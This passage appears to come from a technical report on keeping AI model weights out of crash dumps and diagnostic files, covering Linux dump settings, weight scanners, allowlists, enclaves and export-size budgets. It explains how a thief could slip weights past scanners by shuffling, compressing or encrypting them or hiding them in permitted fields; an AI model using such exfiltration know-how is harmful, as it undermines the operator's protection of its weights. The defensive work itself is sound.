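Linux programs can exclude CPU memory more precisely by calling madvise, a function that gives the kernel instructions about a range of addresses, with the value MADV_DONTDUMP. Linux then leaves that range out of core dumps, even if coredump_filter would include it.

The problem that led to this feature closely resembles the one with weights. QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, holds each virtual machine's entire memory inside its own. When QEMU crashed, its core dump included all of that memory, which was large and of little use for finding bugs in QEMU. The existing filter could exclude whole types of memory but not a particular range. In a kernel mailing list exchange with the Linux manual's maintainer, Michael Kerrisk (2012), the engineer Jason Baron reported that marking the virtual machine's memory shrank a test dump from 383 megabytes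 to 13. Baron also suggested that security-sensitive programs might use the mark to control what a dump contains.

An inference program could mark its offloaded weights and loading buffers in the same way. The dump would still include the rest of the CPU memory, such as the records of requests in progress and the program's data structures, which are usually more useful than the weights for finding a bug.

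This protection covers only the buffers that someone has marked. If a developer adds a step that converts weights to another number format, the converted copy goes into new, unmarked memory. If the program frees a marked buffer and later allocates a replacement, the replacement is also unmarked. These gaps have no visible effect until a crash, but an operator can look for them in a running server because Linux shows the letters "dd" beside marked ranges in /proc/PID/smaps, where PID is the program's ID number. A script could list every large range without those letters and raise an alarm.

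Other tools may copy the marked memory anyway. GDB, the standard Linux debugger, skips it by default, but GDB's *Enable the user to dump all memory regions* (2017) proposed a way to override this. According to the GDB manual, anyone allowed to attach the debugger can now dump all memory by adding "-a" to its gcore command. A process checkpoint has to include marked memory because the program could not resume without it. Kernel crash dumps select pages by type, so the mark shouldn't affect them.

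NVIDIA's documentation describes no option to exclude particular GPU allocations from a dump. The documented options select memory by kind, so an engineer can't leave out 35 gigabytes of weights and keep a few megabytes of index tables in the same global memory. Being able to exclude particular allocations would remove much of the conflict between debugging and keeping the weights secret.

### Switching off a program's dumps

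According to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)* (2026), a program can prevent Linux from writing any core dump when it crashes by calling the function prctl with PR_SET_DUMPABLE and the value 0. This also stops ordinary users from attaching a debugger to the program. An administrator can usually still attach one.

This setting needs no list of buffers, so it also covers buffers added later. But Linux normally sets the value back to 1 whenever a process starts a new program, according to the manual Ubuntu publishes. So if a launch script uses the setting to switch off dumps and then starts the inference server, the setting doesn't carry over to the server. The server has to make the call itself, as does every worker process it starts as a new program.

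Linux also resets the value when a process changes the user account it runs under. The new value comes from a system-wide file, /proc/sys/fs/suid_dumpable, which contains 0 unless an administrator has changed it. If the file contains 1, a server that disables dumps and then switches to a less privileged account will have dumps enabled again. Disabling dumps after the switch avoids this.

PR_SET_DUMPABLE controls the dump that Linux makes. NVIDIA's driver writes GPU core dumps separately, and its documentation does not mention this setting, so operators can't rely on it to stop them. Disabling the Linux dump also deprives engineers of the whole CPU file, including the record of which function failed. On a server with no offloaded weights, that is a large loss for little extra protection against weight theft, though it still keeps passwords from being written to a dump file.

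### Minidumps

A minidump is a compact crash report that normally contains each thread's registers and stack, a list of the program's code files and the reason for the crash. The stack holds a thread's local variables and a record of its unfinished function calls. Programs store large arrays, such as weights, in the heap instead, so an ordinary minidump should contain no weights, even on a host that offloads them.

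Linux doesn't make minidumps itself. A developer has to add a library such as Google's Breakpad or Crashpad, which catches the crash and writes the file. The operator also has to switch off Linux's own core dump. Otherwise Linux may still write one afterwards, leaving a large file that can contain the weights alongside the small, safe minidump.

A minidump can be large, because Windows, where the format originated, has an option to include all of the program's memory without changing the file extension. Some crash libraries can also save short stretches of heap memory near any address they find in a register. These might contain a few weights, but hardly a useful share of a model. Leaking a password or key from the stack is a more realistic danger.

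Minidumps work better for C++ programs than for Python, which most inference servers use at least in part. Python keeps much of its record of function calls in the heap, so a minidump may show which interpreter functions were running but not which line of the server's code had called them. Python's built-in faulthandler module can partly fill this gap by printing those lines when the program crashes.

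### What engineers lose

Engineers can sometimes diagnose a fault without the contents of GPU memory, including the weights. When vLLM's new kernel for GLM-4.5V failed, knowing which kernel was at fault was enough, according to You, because the error lay in the kernel's parameters.

Better preparation can make up for some of the missing memory, and the methods described here don't require the contents of global memory. To trace a fault to a line of source code, the debugger needs line information, which a developer has to include when compiling the program. The standard version of vLLM leaves it out to save space. Even with line information, the debugger may show the wrong line or none, because compilers merge small functions into larger ones. The full chain of merged functions can be recovered from the compiled code, as You describes. The vLLM team used this method and the dump of a running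 program to find a rare hang in one of its attention kernels. The bug came from an example in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of GPU code.

Constant memory is small, but it holds the arguments that the program passed to the kernel, such as addresses and dimensions. Engineers often want to check whether one of those was wrong, so leaving constant memory out can make the dump less useful. Keeping it would add little risk of exposing the weights. However, the user who started the forum thread found that on B200 GPUs the dump sometimes failed or crashed the debugger until they left constant memory out too.

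Diagnosing some faults requires the contents of memory. Suppose one kernel writes a wrong number into a table of positions, and another later uses that number to calculate an address and crashes. The dump identifies the second kernel, although the first caused the fault. To find the first, the engineer would want to see the table and work out what kind of error could have produced the wrong number.

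Silent corruption is even harder to diagnose. A kernel can write wrong values to valid addresses, so the GPU reports no error and the driver writes no dump. The first symptom may be a user complaining about nonsensical output. An engineer would normally compare the layers' results with those from a working version, which requires the actual values and not just a list of kernel names.

Engineers and security staff want the same settings for most crashes, because full dumps are risky, huge and prone to fail. They disagree about rare faults that nobody can reproduce. An engineer who has waited weeks for such a fault may reasonably want a full dump, but that file could contain all the model weights held on a GPU.

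Even then, the weights are usually the least informative part of GPU memory. They don't change while the host serves users, and the operator already has a correct copy. Evidence of the fault is more likely to be in the tables, intermediate results and users' data stored alongside them. You's advice for more complicated memory errors is to isolate the kernel, reproduce the fault in a small example and examine it with Compute Sanitizer. For most operators, leaving global memory out of dumps by default is worth the occasional slower investigation.

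### Research on cleaning crash reports

Cleaning a file after capture keeps more of the evidence, but it works only if the secret data can be identified. Researchers have worked on this for more than twenty years, mainly to protect users of desktop software, whose crash reports can contain private data. *Crashing Privacy* found more than 20,000 session and token IDs, 600 passwords and 9,000 email addresses in six years of crash reports from a web browser.

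*Scrash* (Broadwell, Harren and Sastry, 2003) relies on developers to mark a few sensitive variables in a C program in advance, such as the one that holds a password. It finds which other variables the marked data could reach and rewrites the program to keep all of them in a separate region of memory. After a crash, it can remove that region and leave the rest for the engineer. The paper reports only a small slowdown and little extra work for the developer.

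Scrash doesn't remove every clue about sensitive data. If a program takes one path when a password starts with a lower-case letter and another when it doesn't, the record of which path it took reveals something about the password. Broadwell and colleagues chose to ignore such leaks because removing them would mean removing the registers and the whole call stack, which would leave little to debug with.

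This compromise is much easier to accept for weights than for passwords. A single fact can greatly reduce the number of guesses needed to find a short password, but it is worthless if it concerns one weight and the thief needs billions. Weights are also easier to separate, because inference programs already keep them in a limited number of large blocks and record where those blocks are. A Scrash-like tool for inference hosts could probably use those records instead of analysing the whole program.

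In 2008 Miguel Castro and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed sending engineers a substitute for the user's data. Their system records the conditions the original input had to meet for the program to reach the bug. It then calculates a different input that meets the same conditions but is otherwise unrelated to the original. The system also measures how much the substitute reveals about the original, so users can decide whether to send it. In tests on real bugs, the substitutes reproduced the failures and revealed almost nothing private.

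Many GPU faults look suitable for this approach. The GLM-4.5V fault depended on the model's dimensions, so random weights of the same dimensions should trigger it too. If a fault appears only with particular weight values, replacement weights would be much harder to find, and calculating them would be daunting for a model with billions of weights.

Desensitization, which Georgia Tech researchers presented at a security conference in 2020, reverses Scrash's method. It looks for data likely to help explain a bug or reveal an attack, such as stored memory addresses, and overwrites the rest with zeros. It removed about 81 per cent of the non-zero bytes from core dumps and 49 per cent from minidumps. The researchers made it modular so that others could add ways of recognising useful data. One of them, Ren Ding, said that its security relies on the detection methods it borrows.

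Such a tool should remove most weights even though it can't recognise them, because a weight rarely looks like a valid memory address. But the published percentages come from programs such as web browsers, and none of these three projects dealt with GPU memory. All three aim to protect users from a careless or overly curious recipient. Scrash explicitly trusts the developer because, as Broadwell and colleagues acknowledge, a malicious developer could easily build a hidden channel into the program.

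Cleaning a finished file also leaves the full file on disk until the cleaner runs, and backup software or a colleague may copy it before then. NVIDIA's driver can reduce this risk by passing the dump directly to a cleaning program, so that only the cleaned version reaches the disk. In that mode the driver doesn't insert the process number or time into the file name, so eight processes that crash together may all write to the same file unless the cleaning program gives each file a unique name.

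### Searching a file for weights

A scanner could examine each file before it leaves the host and block any that contains weights. Existing scanners for passwords and keys wouldn't help. The nearest published work on weights is about stealing them. GPUBreach used simple statistics to identify the family a dumped model belonged to. An operator would have to build a weight scanner, in one of two ways.

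The first method is exact matching. The operator takes a short sample from the model at regular intervals and stores a fingerprint of each in an index. The scanner computes the fingerprint at every position in the outgoing file and looks it up in the index. For a 140-gigabyte model, one 32-byte sample every 4,096 bytes gives about 34 million samples. At eight bytes per fingerprint, the index takes about 270 megabytes, and nobody could rebuild the model from it. Any unbroken run of about 4,130 bytes of the model contains at least one complete sample.

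False alarms should be rare if the operator leaves out samples that occur in all sorts of files, such as long runs of zeros. The main difficulty is that the weights may be in a different order in memory than in the file. Suppose a matrix has rows of 16,384 bytes, and the server divides each row equally among eight GPUs, so that each GPU gets 2,048 bytes of every row. If the first row starts on a sample, all the samples from this matrix fall in the slices on the first, third, fifth and seventh GPUs. A dump from any of the other four would produce no match for the matrix. The operator can avoid this by sampling more often or by building the index from the memory of a running host.

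The second way is a statistical test, which looks for data that resembles weights in general. A common format, bfloat16, stores each weight in two bytes. One byte contains the sign and most of the exponent, which gives the number's approximate size. A trained layer's weights usually cluster around zero, so this byte mostly has one of a few values. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, six of the 256 possible values account for about 92 per cent of these bytes. In random data, any six values would account for about 2 per cent.

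This test needs no copy of the model and works whatever order the numbers are in. It will also flag data that isn't weights, such as intermediate results from users' conversations, which would often be useful because those results are sensitive too. The test can't distinguish the operator's secret model from one that anybody can download.

Both methods weaken when something changes the data:

| What has happened to the weights | Exact matching | Statistical test |
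|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Finds them | Probably finds them |
| The server moved them in large blocks | Finds most of them | Probably finds them |
| Someone shuffled the individual numbers | Misses them | Probably finds them |
| Someone changed every number very slightly | Misses them | Probably finds them |
| The server packed them into four bits each | Misses them unless the index covers the packed version | May miss them, because the bytes look more random |
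| Software compressed the file | Misses them until the scanner decompresses it | Same |
| Someone encrypted them | Misses them | Can only detect that the data looks random |

Shuffling defeats exact matching because no original sequence survives, but it leaves the overall mix of values unchanged. Compression removes the regularity that the statistical test looks for. A scanner can undo a standard format such as gzip, which NVIDIA's driver uses, but not a private format or encryption. Blocking everything that looks random would stop encrypted weights, but it would also block ordinary compressed logs, traces and support bundles.

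A scanner is useful against accidents, such as an engineer attaching the wrong file or a script collecting a forgotten dump, because the weights are then likely to be unaltered or compressed in a standard way. Exact matching should come first because a match is strong evidence, and a statistical alarm could prompt a person to look more closely. Neither method can rule out weights that someone has deliberately disguised.

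### Allowing only listed fields

A scanner works from a blocklist: it looks for forbidden content and lets everything else through. An allowlist does the opposite. The operator decides which pieces of information an engineer may receive, and a program copies those into a new file and discards the rest. For a GPU fault, the list might be:

- the type of error, from a fixed set
- the number of the GPU and of the processing unit within it
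- the address of the faulty instruction
- the name of the kernel, if it appears in a list of kernels in that version of the server
- the source file and line number
- the driver and server versions

These fields take a few hundred bytes. Most of them already appear in the log that NVIDIA's driver writes when it detects a fault, so the engineer in the GLM-4.5V case would have had the essential fact.

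If a developer adds a new weight buffer and the blocklist doesn't cover it, the weights end up in the file, and people may not notice. An allowlist excludes the buffer by default. It typically fails by leaving out a field that an engineer needs, which is annoying, especially during an outage, but the engineer notices at once and can ask for the field. An allowlist also doesn't depend on detecting weights, so it works the same way if someone has shuffled, compressed or encrypted them.

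The program has to check the contents of each field as well as its name. A field called "comment" that accepts text of any length could hold an entire model. Numbers need a permitted range, and names should come from a known list wherever possible. The program should build the new file from scratch, because an edited copy of the original may keep data in places that nobody thought to check.

An intruder who controls the host can get around every method in this section, and can replace any scanner or allowlist program that runs there. Checking reports on a separate machine is better, but the intruder can still invent crash reports and hide weights in the permitted fields, for example as false instruction addresses. If each report has room for 100 bytes of hidden data, 140 gigabytes would take 1.4 billion reports. The separate machine could make that theft impractically slow by limiting how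 many reports it accepts, and the intruder couldn't change that limit from the host.

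## Can a fault be diagnosed without moving the memory?

Engineers can diagnose many GPU faults without taking the memory off the host or out of the weight enclave. Apple, Google and Meta each run an AI service on roughly this principle, although they designed those services to protect users' data rather than weights. Faults are harder to diagnose this way when they depend on the actual weights, or when the evidence is somewhere nobody thought to look in advance.

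### An example fault

One of Kaichao You's test programs, for example, runs a tiny neural network with a deliberate bug. One layer's output is 320 bytes, but the code treats it as 83,886,080 bytes and has the GPU fill all of it with ones. The fill kernel runs past the end of the program's memory and causes an illegal memory access.

The ordinary error message does little to locate the bug. The program runs the kernel as part of a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that inference servers often replay to save time. As usual with GPU faults, the error appears only later, in this case when the program tries to print the sum of its results. The CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING setting makes the CPU wait after each launch, but it traces the error only to the graph, not to the kernel inside it. If the network's weights were secret, an engineer would have to find this bug without taking them away.

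### A script that reads the dump on the host

The operator can install a script that opens the GPU core dump on the host, runs a fixed list of debugger commands and exports only their text output. For this fault, the output would include the fill kernel's name and show that the GPU had launched it with 40,960 blocks of 128 threads, or more than five million threads for a layer with 80 outputs. You found the bug from the kernel's name and this oversized launch, using a dump that left out GPU memory.

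The report could also include the number of the block that failed, 17,454. If the blocks shared the work equally, each one wrote 2,048 bytes, so the bad address was about 36 megabytes past the start of the buffer. The GPU raises this error only when a kernel accesses an address outside the program's memory, so the kernel had probably overwritten many megabytes of other data first. The engineer can work this out without seeing any of that data.

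A script can also read the full memory and export only its findings. To check whether a bug has damaged the weights, it could calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the data) for each matrix and compare it with one calculated when the server started. For a model with 1,000 matrices, the report would contain 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Another script could count the entries in an index table that point outside the data they refer to. The operator could also run these checks on a server that hasn't crashed, which would catch some of the corruption that never produces a dump.

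The main drawback is that someone has to decide beforehand what the script should check. If its report doesn't explain the fault, an engineer has to add a command to the script and get the new version approved. If the host has already deleted the dump, they also have to wait for the fault to happen again. The script also needs a debugger on the host, where operators would rather not have one.

Hardware errors and out-of-memory failures don't produce a dump, so a script that reads dumps can't help with them. Some combinations of GPU and driver also fail to write a dump for certain unsupported memory operations, according to You. Some GPUs would reject the example's oversized launch before running it, which wouldn't trigger a dump either.

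### A live debugger on the halted GPU

NVIDIA's driver can also stop the GPU when a fault occurs and wait. An engineer turns this on with the environment variable CUDA_DEVICE_WAITS_ON_EXCEPTION and attaches a debugger after the fault, so the driver doesn't need to write a dump. According to You, all of GPU memory is still intact at that point.

In the example, the engineer could print the address and length that the program passed to the fill kernel and compare them with PyTorch's allocation record. They could then look for the long run of ones to see what else the kernel had damaged. If their first idea was wrong, they could try another straight away.

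Someone who can use a debugger to print the contents of any address can also print weights, and NVIDIA's debugger can save a full GPU core dump on command. The operator would need to record the debugging session, block file transfers from it and limit how much text it can send out.

A halted host also can't serve users. If the operator has split a model over eight GPUs, halting one soon stops the other seven, because each layer needs results from all eight. An automatic health check may then mark the server as failed and restart it, which destroys the evidence before anyone connects. Live debugging therefore suits a test machine or a host taken out of service better than a busy one. To catch a fault that hits one host in a thousand once a week, the operator would have to enable the setting on all thousand and keep someone ready to respond.

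The debugger shows memory only as it is when the GPU stops, so it can't identify an earlier kernel that caused the damage. Silent corruption doesn't stop the GPU.

### An analysis machine inside the weight enclave

If engineers need all of the memory, the operator can copy the dump to another machine in the same weight enclave and bring the tools to it. The server can return to service as soon as it has written the file, and the engineers can spend days analyzing it. Thiergart and colleagues likewise suggest putting any system that needs a lot of data inside the enclave, so that the data doesn't have to cross the boundary.

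The machine needs no GPU, but it does need storage, since full dumps from eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can take up 640 gigabytes. It also needs a debugger and symbols, the information that links machine code to function names and source lines. A compilation cache may ignore a request for line information and reuse an older build without it (You). An operator should check for this before a crash, because getting a replacement build into an enclave may take a while.

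For the example fault, an engineer using the analysis machine would reach the same answer as the script, but with more effort. The machine is more useful when the engineer has to explore, for instance to work out what kind of mistake could have produced the wrong numbers in a table.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard would make exploratory debugging difficult. It bans interactive coding environments from weight enclaves and requires operators to test and sign all code before it runs there. The ban doesn't name debuggers, but a strict reading would exclude NVIDIA's because it is based on GDB, which can run Python code that an engineer types in.

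The operator could then allow only signed scripts on the analysis machine. Engineers would again have to decide in advance what to look for, but they could look for something else in the same dump the next day. A debugger without the Python feature might be a workable compromise. Researchers who study how a model works internally will probably face the same problem, since under the draft they would also work inside the enclave.

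Outside help is also harder to get, because under the draft a vendor's engineer could enter the protected area only with a continuous escort. Showing NVIDIA a dump might therefore mean bringing someone to the building. Enclaves can't connect directly to each other over a network, so an operator with enclaves in several places would probably want an analysis machine in each.

### Reproducing the fault with random weights

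Engineers can instead reproduce the fault on a machine that has never held the secret weights. They create a model with the same dimensions, fill it with random numbers and run the same software on the same type of GPU. vLLM has a "dummy" loading option that fills the model with random numbers.

The example fault doesn't depend on the value of any weight, and You's program already uses random weights and random input. Once a fault appears under these conditions, engineers can use any tool, make full dumps and send everything to NVIDIA. The model's dimensions and some of its code leave the enclave, so a company that keeps its architecture secret still reveals part of it.

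Some faults won't appear with random weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the trained weights determine which experts process each token, and some experts may be much busier than others. Random weights distribute the tokens differently. If a buffer overflows only when one expert receives an unusually large share, a test with random weights may never trigger the fault.

A model with random weights also writes nonsense and rarely produces the token that ends an answer. Its answers therefore tend to run to the maximum length, and the server's memory fills up in a different pattern than it does with the real model. If the random weights are too large, the results can grow from layer to layer until they overflow, causing an error that the real model doesn't have.

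Engineers can make the test more realistic by exporting a few facts about the real model. The average and spread of each matrix would help them choose random numbers of the right size. For 1,000 matrices, these statistics take up 8 kilobytes at four bytes per number. The GPUBreach experiments showed that such statistics can reveal which open model a company started from, but nobody could run the model with them. A count of the tokens each expert received when the server failed would let engineers recreate the same load in the test. If the fault depends on a particular prompt, they will also need that prompt, which may be private.

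Random weights can't reproduce a defect in one particular chip. They are also unlikely to reproduce a fault that depends on the exact timing of messages between GPUs under real traffic.

| Arrangement | What leaves the host | Main cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script on the host | A short text report | Someone has to write and approve the questions in advance | Questions nobody anticipated, and errors that produce no dump |
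| Live debugger | Whatever the engineer can see on the screen | The host stops serving users, and the engineer can read weights | Rare faults, silent corruption, and damage that an earlier kernel caused |
| Analysis machine | The full dump, which stays inside the enclave | Storage, approved tools and staff with access | Errors that produce no dump, and evidence that later work has overwritten |
| Random weights | The model's dimensions and some code | Test GPUs and time to recreate the fault | Faults that depend on trained weights, real traffic or one defective chip |

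For most faults, it makes sense to start with the script's report and then try to reproduce the fault with random weights, because neither step requires a person to see the real weights. The analysis machine is worth building for faults that these steps can't diagnose. Live debugging on a host with real weights should be the last resort.

### Services that export only short reports

Apple runs the AI features that are too demanding for its phones and computers on a service called Private Cloud Compute. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 introduction to the service, the machines have no remote shell (a way to type commands from another computer), no interactive debugger, none of the tools that debugging requires and no general-purpose logging system. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave a machine.

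The ban on special access applies even during an outage. Apple argues that emergency access is very hard to limit while administrators are using it. For example, someone backing up a live server could accidentally copy users' data.

Apple's rules for Private Cloud Compute let only logs specified in advance leave a machine, which should keep crash dumps from leaving. Apple also forbids keeping users' data for debugging after the service has returned its answer. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a program called splunkloggingd filters each machine's logs, and Apple has released the program's source code. Researchers can also run the service's software in a virtual machine on a Mac, much as an engineer would reproduce a fault away from the production host.

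These rules don't depend on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres, with the same ban on privileged access. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over that summer.

Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, disables core dumps in production. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed it for the security company NCC Group at Google's request. They read the configuration of the three programs that, according to Google, handle raw user data, including the one that runs the model. Google then crashed each program while the reviewers watched on a shared screen, and no core dump appeared. The test didn't cover GPU core dumps, because the service runs its models on Google's TPU chips.

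The review also found that information could still get out after a crash. Google's crash investigation tool showed developers the program's error output, which could include anything the program had printed. Google replied that wherever its software handles user data, a filter removes all text from log messages except the fixed wording that programmers wrote into the code. Google tests the filter automatically but doesn't rule out bugs. The model-serving program also had two settings that enabled a remote core dump feature, which Google said collected only metadata and no memory contents.

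Bursell (2023) writes in *Confidential Computing* that log entries and error messages can reveal information to people other than the engineers who need them. Error output is more likely to expose a user's prompt than a useful share of the weights, because PyTorch shortens large arrays when it prints them.

Google has a separate repair mode that gives staff wider access to a machine. According to Google, the machine needs a fresh installation to enter this mode, and staff can't use it to reach data while the service is loaded. An operator could apply the same rule to weights by wiping a faulty host before letting engineers debug it freely with random weights.

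Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, is the closest of the three to the script on the host. Staff can't log in to its production virtual machines. Each machine has a small diagnostic service that provides a limited set of information and restricts how often staff can make certain requests. Crash reports leave out any entry in the chain of function calls that doesn't match a known function, because Meta says such an entry could be user data after a memory error. Application logs can leave the machine only if they match approved message patterns.

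If the aim were to protect weights, Meta's design would need to restrict a virtual machine's logs before the machine loads the model. Currently, logs can leave without restriction during startup, until the machine has created the key for its encrypted connections and linked it to a signed record of its software. After that, the logs are permanently restricted. Users' requests arrive only once the restriction is in place, but the machine might load the model earlier.

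### What confidential computing changes

All three companies use confidential computing in at least part of their service. The processor isolates a virtual machine from the computer that hosts it and encrypts its memory, so even an administrator of the host can't read it. The operator can also deliver the weights encrypted and have them decrypted only inside the protected area, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. If the machine has a GPU, the system also encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU, as Google Cloud describes.

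If the host makes an image of such a virtual machine's memory, the protected parts should be unreadable. But when the inference program crashes, Linux inside the virtual machine writes an ordinary core dump, in which any weights are readable. If it saves the dump to an unencrypted disk that the host controls, the host's administrator can read those weights.

NVIDIA's H100 GPU has three confidential computing settings: off, on, and developer mode. When confidential computing is on, the GPU blocks the host from its protected memory. It also disables the performance counters that many profilers need, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. Engineers can still time the program's operations from the CPU. Developer mode imitates the "on" setting but turns off the security protections so that profilers work.

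GPU core dumps also need developer mode, and switching to it requires a GPU reset. The reset erases the evidence, so the engineer has to reproduce the fault afterwards. Developer mode is best kept for test machines with random weights. Before a production host receives the key that decrypts the real weights, the operator's systems should check that its GPUs are not in developer mode.

Thiergart and colleagues want stronger isolation than this. Under their draft, each accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) would itself block the host's access to sensitive memory, and even a host administrator couldn't override the block. The chip would receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally, and encrypt it again before putting it anywhere the host could read. They point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still rely on the CPU's protections to isolate memory, and that vendors don't claim their commercial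 products resist physical attacks.

Although the draft doesn't discuss GPU core dumps, this rule would require the chip to encrypt its memory before the driver writes it to one. At present, NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the host's CPU, writes GPU memory to the file in readable form. If only the analysis machine in the enclave had the decryption key, a thief who found a forgotten dump on shared storage couldn't read it.

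A debugger for such a chip would also be vulnerable to the composition attacks that Thiergart and colleagues warn of, in which someone combines permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal. For example, an intruder could repeat a command that reads four bytes until they had copied a whole matrix. The chip or the enclave would have to limit how much its answers reveal in total.

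### Dumps that stay on the host

If a full dump stays on the host, other users of the machine may try to read it. In May 2025 the security company Qualys disclosed flaws in two Linux programs that handle core dumps, Apport (CVE-2025-5054), which Ubuntu uses, and systemd-coredump (CVE-2025-4598), which Red Hat and Fedora use.

Both flaws were race conditions. An attacker with an ordinary account could crash a program that ran with higher privileges, then quickly start another process with the same ID number. The crash handler would treat the new process as the one that had crashed, and could give the attacker access to the privileged program's dump. Qualys demonstrated the attack on a program that checks passwords and obtained password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores passwords.

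The demonstration relied on a program that ordinary users can start but that runs with an administrator's rights. Inference servers don't usually run this way, so the flaws probably didn't let attackers read weights directly on most hosts. The flaws also didn't involve GPU core dumps. But an operator who keeps CPU dumps on a host depends on crash handlers like these to control who can read the dumps. Installing the fixes and keeping unrelated users off inference hosts would reduce the risk.

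Encryption can protect a dump even if someone gets hold of the file. A program on the host can encrypt each dump with a public key before writing it to disk, while the private key that decrypts it exists only on the analysis machine. This protects files from earlier crashes, but not the weights in the memory of a host that an intruder already controls.

Apple's method also handles deletion. Each Private Cloud Compute machine encrypts its data volume with random keys that change at every restart, and it doesn't keep the old ones, so restarting makes everything on the volume permanently unreadable. A Linux operator could do much the same by storing dumps on a partition whose key exists only in memory. But if the whole machine crashes, the restart also destroys the evidence of the fault.

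ClickHouse, a database company, began collecting crash reports from its cloud servers in February 2026 and warns customers that the reports may contain encryption keys and login details. It stores them in the same region as the customer's service, deletes them after a set period and lets customers opt out.

On an inference host, systemd deletes old core dumps from its own directory after some days or weeks, depending on the version. It doesn't delete the GPU core dumps that NVIDIA's driver leaves in a program's working directory, so the operator needs a separate deletion rule for those. The retention period should be long enough for an engineer to write a second script and run it on the same dump.

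## How small must an exported file be?

A cap of about 16 megabytes per file is small enough to make stealing a trillion-weight model through diagnostic exports very slow, but only if the whole fleet of inference hosts sends out no more than about 20 such files a day. If each of a thousand hosts may send 20 a day, a thief could take the entire model within a few days.

### Why size is a useful test

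A size limit can be enforced without knowing what a file contains. A scanner would miss encrypted weights, but they still take up space. A gateway, a separate machine that all outgoing files must pass through, can count the bytes, so even an intruder who controls the inference host and disguises a file can't change the count.

The test would block a harmless allocation record of several gigabytes, and it does little to protect small secrets, such as a password or the few hundred megabytes of matrices that a company has added to an open model.

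### How long a leak would take

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), occupies 1,000 gigabytes. If the operator splits it evenly over eight GPUs, each holds 125 gigabytes of weights. A full core dump from one GPU then contains an eighth of the model, and dumps from all eight contain the whole model.

A cap of 0.1 gigabytes per file would block every one of those dumps. That is enough to stop an engineer who attaches the wrong file by accident. But a thief on the host can cut the weights into 10,000 pieces and export each piece as a separate file. The time this takes is

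T = W / (r × F × C)

where T is the number of days needed to leak the model, W is the model's size in gigabytes, F is the number of files exported per day and C is the cap per file in gigabytes. The remaining term, r, is the factor by which a thief can shrink the weights before sending them.

If each file is capped at 0.1 gigabytes and the whole fleet can send 20 files a day, 2 gigabytes can leave each day. The model takes 500 days to leak at r = 1 and 125 days at r = 4. If the operator instead lets each of 1,000 hosts send 20 files a day, 2,000 gigabytes can leave each day, and the time at r = 1 falls to half a day.

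| Rule | Files per day | Cap per file | Total per day | T at r = 1 | T at r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet shares 20 files | 20 | 0.1 GB | 2 GB | 500 days | 125 days |
| Each of 1,000 hosts may send 20 files | 20,000 | 0.1 GB | 2,000 GB | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| The fleet shares 20 smaller files | 20 | 0.016 GB | 0.32 GB | 3,125 days | 781 days |

The first two rules have the same cap per file, but one gives a thousand times more protection than the other. A cap per file therefore also needs a limit on total exports across the whole fleet over a long period. Otherwise, adding hosts would let an attacker steal the weights faster, even if no security setting changed.

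The formula describes the worst case, in which every exported file carries a new piece of the model and the thief can collect them all. Accidental leaks would be much slower, since most files would hold no weights and many of the others would repeat the same ones. However, T is the time to copy the whole model, and part of a model can already be valuable. Smaller models also leak sooner. At 2 gigabytes a day and r = 1, a 140-gigabyte model takes 70 days.

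Two gigabytes a day is worth worrying about, even though the busy host imagined earlier sends out 3.5 gigabytes of text a day by itself. Customers would notice if weights replaced that text, but nobody outside the company is waiting for a diagnostic file, and an engineer who finds one unreadable may assume that the dump failed.

### Choosing the budget

The daily export budget should be small enough that leaking the model takes longer than the operator needs to notice the leak. The intruder at Okta had access to the support files for 19 days. In that time, a budget of 2 gigabytes a day would have let out 38 gigabytes, about 4 per cent of the example model at r = 1 and 15 per cent at r = 4. A thief who stays hidden for about two years, as Storm-0558 may have done at Microsoft, would have time to complete even a leak that takes 500 days.

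Rearranging the formula gives the size cap for a chosen leak time: C = W / (r × F × T). With r = 4, 20 files a day and a target of a little over two years, the cap is about 16 megabytes. Short text reports produced by a script on the host fit easily, as does an ordinary support bundle from NVIDIA's script, which is a few megabytes. A GPU core dump from an H100 may not fit even if it excludes GPU memory, because the registers alone can take up 35 megabytes.

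An operator who finds 16 megabytes too restrictive could instead cap the total size of all files exported while the model is in service. Under a cap of 25 gigabytes, those files could hold at most a tenth of the example model at r = 4. That would allow about 700 dumps of 35 megabytes each, or fewer, larger files when a fault requires them. A total cap also limits a patient thief, who could get around any daily limit by spreading the exports over more days.

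A single budget has to cover every route by which files leave. If support bundles, profiling traces and crash reports each have their own allowance, a thief can use all three. The gateway should count bytes as well as files. Honest engineers often split a large archive to fit an attachment limit, and a rule that checks only the size of each part would let the whole archive through.

Dividing the budget equally among hosts doesn't work well. Two gigabytes a day shared by 1,000 hosts leaves 2 megabytes for each, which is too little for the one host with an interesting fault, and the other 999 don't need their share. A shared pool is more practical, although a single bad software release could crash hundreds of hosts and use up the pool in minutes. In that case, the gateway could accept the first few reports of each type of error and hold back the rest, since engineers rarely need hundreds of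 copies of the same crash. If the pool runs out on a day without an outage, that would be a good reason to investigate.

### Size limits on the host

RLIMIT_CORE sets the largest core file, in bytes, that Linux will write for a program, but Linux ignores this limit when it pipes the dump to a helper program, such as systemd-coredump on servers that use systemd. An operator who sets the limit to 100 megabytes therefore can't assume that every dump will stay below that size. According to Linux man-pages, Linux can pass the limit to the helper, and the usual systemd configuration does so, but enforcement then depends on the helper.

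systemd-coredump has size settings of its own, which systemd's *coredump.conf(5)* lists with their defaults:

| Setting | What it limits | Default on a 64-bit system |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessSizeMax | The largest dump from which the program will extract a call stack | 32 GiB |
| ExternalSizeMax | The largest dump it will save as a separate file | 32 GiB |
| JournalSizeMax | The largest dump it will save in the system log | 767 MiB |
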